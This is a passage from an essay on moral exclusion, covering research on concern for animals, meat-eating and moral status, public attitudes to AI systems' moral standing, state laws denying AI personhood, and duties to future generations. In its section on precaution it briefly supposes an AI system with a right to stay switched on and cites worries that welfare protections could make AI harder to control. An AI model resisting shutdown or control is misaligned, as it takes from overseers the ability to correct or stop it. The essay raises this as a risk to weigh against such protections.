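Which of the two tasks is more realistic depends on what people are distributing. Money and time are limited, so the 100 points are a reasonable model for them. Fairness isn't used up in the same way. A father who thinks a foreigner deserves an honest trial has not taken anything from his daughter, although the trial itself will cost somebody money. The 100-point limit is therefore relevant to the attitudes about resources and sacrifice that Opotow describes, but hardly to her question of who should be treated fairly.

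Crimston and colleagues write that there "seems little doubt" that moral boundaries have been expanding over time. The essayist Gwern Branwen (2019) doubts this in *The narrowing circle*, arguing that believers in expansion pick the cases that suit them and overlook beings that now receive less moral consideration, such as gods, the dead, some infants and people with disabilities, and the animals in factory farms.

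These examples are not equally good. People who stop sacrificing to a god have usually stopped believing that he exists, which tells us little about how far their concern reaches. Something similar may be true of the dead. Factory farming is harder to explain this way, because people still believe that the animals exist. It also shows that a society's professed concern for animals and its treatment of them can move in opposite directions, so "the circle" may be growing by one measure and shrinking by another. Even the genuine successes often don't involve outsiders entering the circle. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* observes that societies rarely gave women literally no moral standing. Women mostly gained greater weight inside a circle they already belonged to.

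### Dogs, pigs and snails

In *Longitudinal Effects of Human Supremacy Beliefs and Vegetarianism Threat on Moral Exclusion*, Leite, Dhont and Hodson gave American adults a list of 20 animals and asked them to select those they felt morally obliged to show concern for. Ninety per cent chose dogs, 79 per cent dolphins, 58 per cent cows, 51 per cent pigs, 49 per cent chickens and 29 per cent snails.

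To find out what lay behind these choices, Leite and colleagues surveyed the same 219 people twice, 16 months apart. Those who believed more strongly in human supremacy at the start later included fewer animals of every kind, even after accounting for the animals they had first included (coefficients from −0.18 to −0.25). People who saw vegetarianism as a threat to their country's customs later included fewer food animals (−0.14) and, unexpectedly, fewer appealing wild animals such as chimpanzees (−0.18). This belief did not predict whether they later included pets, snakes or snails. Excluding animals at the start did not predict either belief later, which suggests that the beliefs come first.

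That is better evidence than a single survey could give, but Leite and colleagues acknowledge that two rounds are too few to separate real change from stable differences between people. The cause and effect also overlap somewhat. One item on the supremacy scale says that an animal's life is "just not of equal value" to a human being's, and anyone who agrees has already said something about whether animals count. The result about vegetarianism is more informative, because a person can resent vegetarians without holding any view about pigs. People sometimes seem to turn against an animal because they resent the people defending it.

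Eating meat may also reduce people's moral concern for animals. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) had participants eat either dried beef or dried nuts and then answer questions about animals. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef also led them to credit the cow with less capacity to suffer, though indirectly, through their other judgements. Participants did not choose their snack for moral reasons, so a low opinion of cows probably did not lead them to eat the beef.

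Later studies have tested a milder reminder that animals become meat. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 959 meat-eaters rated the mental capacities of a cow and a lamb, one bound for a paddock and the other for slaughter. The animal bound for slaughter averaged 4.66 out of 7, against 4.81 for the other. The effect is small but real, since it repeats an earlier result in a much larger sample. However, the grazing animal always came first, so participants might have rated the other animal lower just because it came second. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, varied the order in the first of two studies and still found a drop, about half as large in standardised terms. In their second study, a written reminder of slaughter made no significant difference unless it came with a picture of slaughter.

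### From exclusion to moral status

Findings about why people exclude animals don't settle how people ought to treat pigs, but they can contribute to a four-step argument about moral status.

1. People exclude animals partly because the animals are useful to them or in conflict with them.
2. Neither usefulness nor conflict bears on whether an animal's interests count.
3. A judgement that irrelevant influences have shaped deserves less trust.
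4. People should therefore re-examine their exclusion of animals.

The psychological claim at the start is plausible but needs some revision. In Opotow's experiments, usefulness worked in the beetle's favour, though Hafer and Olson disputed whether exclusion explained the effect. A beetle can pollinate without being harmed, whereas using a pig for meat requires killing it. Presumably, people exclude an animal when they have an interest in doing something that harms it, so usefulness leads to exclusion only when the use is harmful.

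Few Americans eat snails, starfish or bats, yet all three ranked below pigs in moral concern in the survey by Leite and colleagues. An animal's looks and strangeness seem to matter at least as much as whether people eat it. People also respond to a more defensible consideration, the richness of the mind they think an animal has. Across the 32 animals in another part of the replication by Jacobs and colleagues, those credited with richer minds were also those people thought it more wrong to eat (a correlation of 0.83 between the animals' average ratings). Eating animals therefore explains only part of where people place them in the moral circle, and that part may be modest.

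The claim that usefulness and conflict are irrelevant is sound if it is read narrowly, as a claim about whether a being's interests count at all. A farmer's conflict with locusts gives him a good reason to kill them, but no grounds for thinking that a locust's pain, if it feels any, is worth nothing. Conflict can affect whose interests prevail, but weighing interests against each other already assumes that they all count. The point about usefulness is easy to see with people, since the Japanese Americans of wartime Hawaii would have mattered just as much if nobody had needed their labour.

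Distrusting a judgement because of where it came from is riskier. Everyone who eats bread has an interest in believing that wheat has no feelings, and the belief is almost certainly true. Some very convenient exclusions are correct. But when a belief is convenient, we have a reason to check it by some means that the interested party doesn't control. Wheat is quick to check, because plants have no nervous system and do nothing that needs feelings to explain it. The result is different for pigs, which have brains and pain receptors and learn to avoid what hurts them. Asking vegetarians would be a poorer check, since they have their own reasons to think well of pigs.

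Inclusion is open to the same suspicion. If we discount a judgement because it suits our appetites, we should also discount one that depends on a friendly face. Crimston and colleagues report that people give more moral concern to things they can easily think of as human, and Helen's dolphin probably gets its 3 for a similar reason. A consistent re-examination might raise the fish and the chicken, but it might also lower the redwood and perhaps, slightly, the dolphin. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust the present ranking, but it doesn't settle which way to correct it.

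Showing that someone had a bad reason for excluding pigs from moral concern leaves open whether there is a good one. Settling that requires a criterion for inclusion. Singer's criterion is sentience, the capacity for good or bad experiences. In a passage that the blog post *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004) reproduces, he says that the circle should include every being that can feel pleasure or pain, because these are the beings whose welfare our actions can affect. By this standard, the circle includes pigs and chickens but not apple trees. Whether it includes snails depends on evidence that is still uncertain.

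If sentience is what matters and pigs are sentient, their interests count. That conclusion doesn't depend on the dried beef study, but the psychology is still useful in two ways. Many people feel strongly that a pig's interests hardly matter, and treat the feeling as evidence against criteria like Singer's. If the feeling comes partly from wanting to eat bacon, it is weaker evidence than they suppose. Sentience is also a question of fact, and meat-eaters' answers to it seem biased. The measured bias is far too small to explain the whole difference in how people regard dogs and pigs, but it is a reason to rely more on physiology and behaviour, and less on general impressions, when deciding what a pig can feel.

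Even someone who accepts all this can deny that animals belong inside the scope of justice. In the eighteenth century, David Hume held that we owe gentle treatment to creatures much weaker than ourselves, but not justice, which he thought exists only among rough equals. In the twentieth, John Rawls thought cruelty to animals wrong, but he put our duties to them under compassion and humanity and reserved strict justice for beings capable of a sense of justice. The usual reply is that some human beings permanently lack this capacity because of severe cognitive disabilities, and few of us would deny that they can be treated unjustly.

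The views of Hume and Rawls are hard to reconcile with Opotow's definition, in which those outside the scope of justice also seem acceptable to harm. Both philosophers place animals outside that scope but hold that harming them without good reason is wrong. If Rawls were asked on a questionnaire whether considerations of fairness apply to beetles, his answer would class him as an excluder, along with people who pull the legs off them. In practice, his view differs from Singer's in the kind of complaint one can make on an animal's behalf. If a developer drains the last pond in a district, Rawls can object that the frogs will suffer, but not that people already had the other nine ponds and the frogs were due one.

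## AI systems and future people

In research published in 2024, psychologists had 693 people fill in the Moral Expansiveness Scale with some new entries added. Out of a maximum of 3, family and others close to home averaged 2.86, members of other groups 1.57, and animals and nature 1.56. People who will live between 100 and 100,000 years from now averaged 1.02, and AI and other technology 0.44.

It is hard to know whether either of the two lowest scores amounts to moral exclusion. Someone who gives an AI system a score of 0 may believe that it cannot be wronged, and may be right. Future people will have feelings and interests much like ours, but nobody can yet meet them, hear their complaints or bargain with them.

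### What affects concern for AI

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) examined which qualities lead people to include AI systems. In four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information. Some read that Corion was autonomous and that, when a cool breeze blew in, it switched itself on and gave up its calculations to read about wind and heat. Some read that it was sentient and that the breeze gave it intense pleasure. In the later experiments, others read that it was both or neither. All of them then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and told it to work overtime while its colleagues stopped.

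Participants rated their agreement with statements that applied Opotow's question about the scope of justice to machines, such as "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to robots/AIs too".

The first two experiments, with about 250 people each, tested autonomy and sentience separately. Autonomy raised scores on this scope-of-justice measure by 0.33 standard deviations and sentience by 0.26, both small effects. The other two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, varied both qualities at once, which allows a fairer comparison. In these, sentience explained about 2 per cent of the variation in scope-of-justice scores and autonomy about 1 per cent. Autonomy also made people see AI as slightly more harmful, explaining 1 per cent of the variation in perceived harm in the first of these two experiments and 0.3 per cent in the second. Sentience had no significant effect on perceived harm.

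Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raises moral consideration more than autonomy does, and that autonomy raises perceived threat more. The two larger experiments support these conclusions, but in the first two experiments the differences were tiny and ran in the opposite direction. The average effects across all outcomes were much larger, at 0.90 standard deviations for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. However, those averages include how sentient and how autonomous Corion seemed, which the descriptions were almost certain to affect.

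In the larger experiments, people were least willing to apply fairness to AI after reading about a Corion with neither quality. Either quality alone raised their willingness, and both together did not raise it significantly further.

When a beetle's interests conflicted sharply with theirs, Opotow's students were less inclined to apply fairness to it if it resembled people. By analogy, people who see an AI system as a rival for their jobs might show it less moral concern if it is human-like. This hasn't been tested. Corion wasn't competing with the participants, and those who read that it was autonomous became slightly more wary of AI and slightly more willing to include it. To test the analogy, an experimenter would need to vary how human Corion seems and whether it competes with the reader, then ask about fairness.

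An experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) provides more direct evidence that using robots lowers concern for them. People who read about robots doing hazardous work gave them an average moral concern rating of 35.3, against 51.1 in the control group (a difference of 0.57 standard deviations). They also rated the robots as less able to understand harm, which partly accounted for the difference in concern. Meat-eaters similarly rate a cow's mental capacity lower when it is bound for slaughter, though the robots, unlike the cow, may have had no such capacity.

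For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. Even when respondents imagined an AI system that they were confident had experiences, they supported giving it responsibilities more strongly than giving it protections. Strong majorities wanted it to be accountable for its actions and to behave fairly. Both groups were divided on whether its welfare deserved protection for its own sake, and they supported protecting it much less than protecting animals or the environment. Many respondents apparently expect fairness from such a system but are less sure that people would owe it fair treatment.

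Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) reports the views of 353 people who had used AI for mental-health or emotional support. Thirty-eight per cent favoured limited rights for some very advanced systems, 8 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually have rights similar to ours, and 34 per cent wanted no rights for any AI. People who use AI for such support may well be more sympathetic to it than other Americans.

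### Precaution and mistaken inclusion

The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long want society to start preparing now for AI systems that may matter morally. As Dreksler and colleagues report, Long and his co-authors argue that a realistic possibility of subjective experience is reason enough to look for risks to a system's welfare and reduce them. Most people would require much more confidence. When asked how confident they would have to be that a system had experiences before giving it any moral consideration, members of the public gave a median answer of 67 per cent and researchers 65 per cent. But people sometimes act on less confidence than that, as a surgeon would by refusing to start cutting if there seemed to be a one in ten chance that the patient could still feel the knife.

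The number of systems affected could also be very large. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems with subjective experience. The median forecast was that within five years of the first such system, these systems could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents experts who think the subject is important.

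In 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". He worries about systems that seem conscious but aren't. People might give such a system time, money and loyalty that other people need. Caviola and Saad also mention concerns that moral consideration for AI could let the humans responsible for algorithmic harm escape blame, and that welfare protections could make AI systems harder to control.

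Wrongly excluding an AI system that has feelings harms the system, while wrongly including one that has none burdens people, by an amount that depends on the protection. A rule against tormenting chatbots for fun would burden people very little, even if no chatbot ever feels anything. A right to stay switched on could be disastrous if the system is dangerous, which is a lot to risk on a one in ten chance that it feels something. Precaution is therefore a good argument for protections that burden people little, but a poor one for protections that carry heavy burdens or serious risks. Suleyman's objection is strongest against this second kind of protection. It is weaker against research, because learning which systems have feelings would help people avoid both mistakes.

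Most people on both sides assume that moral status depends on feelings. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) question this for political purposes. They start from Rawls's later work, in which a person, politically speaking, is anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so an AI system with both would be a person with claims of its own, even if it felt nothing. They don't think any current system qualifies, and they expect that developers would have to build these capacities in deliberately. They also wouldn't simply give such a system the same rights as a human being, because its identity, motives and conditions for survival would be so different.

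On this view, a machine without feelings could be inside the scope of justice while a pig remained outside. One objection is that nothing can go badly for a being that feels nothing, so it is hard to see how an unfair trial would harm it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that our own dignity rests on our ability to reason and act morally, and that we would wrong people if we treated them merely as things that feel pleasure and pain. That is true of people, but people also have feelings, so it doesn't show that the ability to reason would be enough without feelings. The proposal avoids the dispute about consciousness, but somebody would have to decide whether a system really has a sense of justice or only imitates one.

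At least nine American state legislatures have introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had passed theirs by the end of 2024. Rost contrasts the legislators' certainty with Anthropic's description of the moral status of its own model, Claude, as "deeply uncertain".

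In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. As background, Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had made robots their chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office. A Kentucky legislator proposed a similar law in September. It would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

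Denying AI systems legal personhood doesn't necessarily exclude them morally. A dog is not a legal person, but the law still punishes cruelty to dogs, and a corporation is a legal person that feels nothing. Keeping the blame for a machine's actions with the people behind it is also sensible. The Missouri House bill *HB 1769* goes further and would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law. This would settle a factual question by vote, including for systems nobody has built yet. Rost suggests giving such laws an expiry date, perhaps after ten years, so that legislators would have to re-examine the evidence. In the meantime, the liability rules could stay as they are.

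### People who do not exist yet

The 2024 research on future generations consisted of five new studies and a reanalysis of an earlier one, with a total of 4,032 participants. In one study, 682 people rated their concern for the same ten kinds of being, from a relative to an apple tree, living at different dates. Average concern fell gradually with distance in time, from 1.83 for beings alive today to 1.66 for those in 100 years, 1.52 in 1,000 years and 1.37 in 10,000 years.

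The research focused mainly on longtermists, people who believe strongly that the welfare of future generations matters and that present action can protect it. In the study of 693 people, longtermists gave future people higher scores than other participants did, by 0.36 standard deviations for someone living in 100 years and 0.85 for someone living in 100,000. In most of the studies, they also showed more concern for present beings, although critics suspect them of caring less about people alive now. In one study there was no significant difference. But the Moral Expansiveness Scale involves no trade-offs, so these results don't show what longtermists would do if money for future people had to come from people alive today.

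A further study of 1,166 people examined why longtermists gave higher scores. A sense of obligation to future people accounted for much more of the difference than identification with all humanity did (indirect effects of 0.46 and 0.08). But feeling obliged to protect future people is already very close to giving them moral concern, so this result may not mean that a feeling of connection, which Opotow thought important, matters less here.

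Opotow and Weiss (2000), in *New Ways of Thinking about Environmentalism*, apply moral exclusion to environmental disputes and describe three forms of denial. People deny how severe the damage is, deny that certain people have a stake, or deny their own part in it. Suppose a town council buries toxic waste in cheap drums that will probably begin to leak in 150 years. One councillor says that a small leak never hurt anyone. Another says that people who haven't been born have no say in the town's budget. A third says that every town does the same and this one's share is trivial.

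Only the second councillor has clearly denied that the victims have a claim. The others may think that future residents deserve clean water but be deceiving themselves about the leak or their own responsibility for it. Bandura would call that moral disengagement. Or they may just be mistaken about the chemistry, which is not denial.

Even if nobody is in denial, the council may neglect future residents for reasons other than moral exclusion, such as uncertainty about whether the drums will leak or whether anyone will still live nearby. If the councillors would accept the same odds for people who live beside the dump today, their attitude to risk explains the decision. Otherwise, uncertainty is not the whole explanation.

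Discounting is another possible reason. Economists often reduce the value of future costs by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3 per cent a year, $1 million of damage in 150 years counts as about $12,000 today. This can be fair to future residents, since $12,000 invested now at 3 per cent would grow to about $1 million by then. But the council has to invest the money. If it spends the $12,000 on a car park instead, the people who drink the water get no compensation. Some people would discount the damage simply because it happens later, so that an illness counts for less because of the patient's date of birth. This is closer to moral exclusion, although it still gives the patient's interests some weight.

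Future residents also can't vote. The councillors may care about them and still buy the cheap drums, because today's taxpayers would have to pay for better ones and could vote the council out. In that case, appealing to the councillors' consciences won't help much, and the town may need a rule that binds them. But the lack of a vote is only part of the explanation, because today's voters could reward a council for buying better drums if they cared enough.

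Finally, perhaps nobody thought 150 years ahead. As with the colleague who booked an upstairs room, the best evidence is how the councillors react when somebody points out the omission. Thoughtlessness can't explain the low scores in the 2024 research, because the psychologists asked about future people explicitly. But the scores measure concern rather than beliefs about fairness, so they don't show that people place future people outside the scope of justice. To find that out, researchers would have to ask whether fairness applies to future people, as Lima-Nunes and colleagues did for Brazilian immigrants, and keep the size and likelihood of the harm the same for present and future victims.

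Philosophers also disagree about whether justice ought to cover future people. If justice exists only among rough equals, as Hume thought, future people seem to fall outside it, since we can poison their water and they can do nothing to us. Rawls left animals out of strict justice but included future generations. He asked what people would agree to save for their successors if they didn't know which generation they belonged to.

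Anyone who includes future people faces the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Our choices affect who will exist. The council's decision changes the town's taxes and jobs, which gradually changes who meets whom and when they have children. After 150 years, the residents may all be different people from those who would have lived there if the council had bought better drums. Suppose that one of them, Anna, falls ill from the water. With better drums, she would never have been born. If her life is still worth living, the council has not made her worse off, so it is hard to say what injustice it has done her.

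One answer to the non-identity problem is that the council can violate Anna's right to clean water without making her worse off overall. Another is that a future with sick people in it is worse than one with the same number of healthy people, even if they are different people. The second answer explains why the cheap drums were a bad choice, but it doesn't treat the choice as an injustice to Anna, so it fits awkwardly with moral exclusion, which requires somebody to have been left out. The problem doesn't change the council's attitude, however. A councillor who thinks fairness has nothing to do with whoever drinks the water in 150 years has placed those people outside his scope of justice, even though nobody can yet know who they will be.
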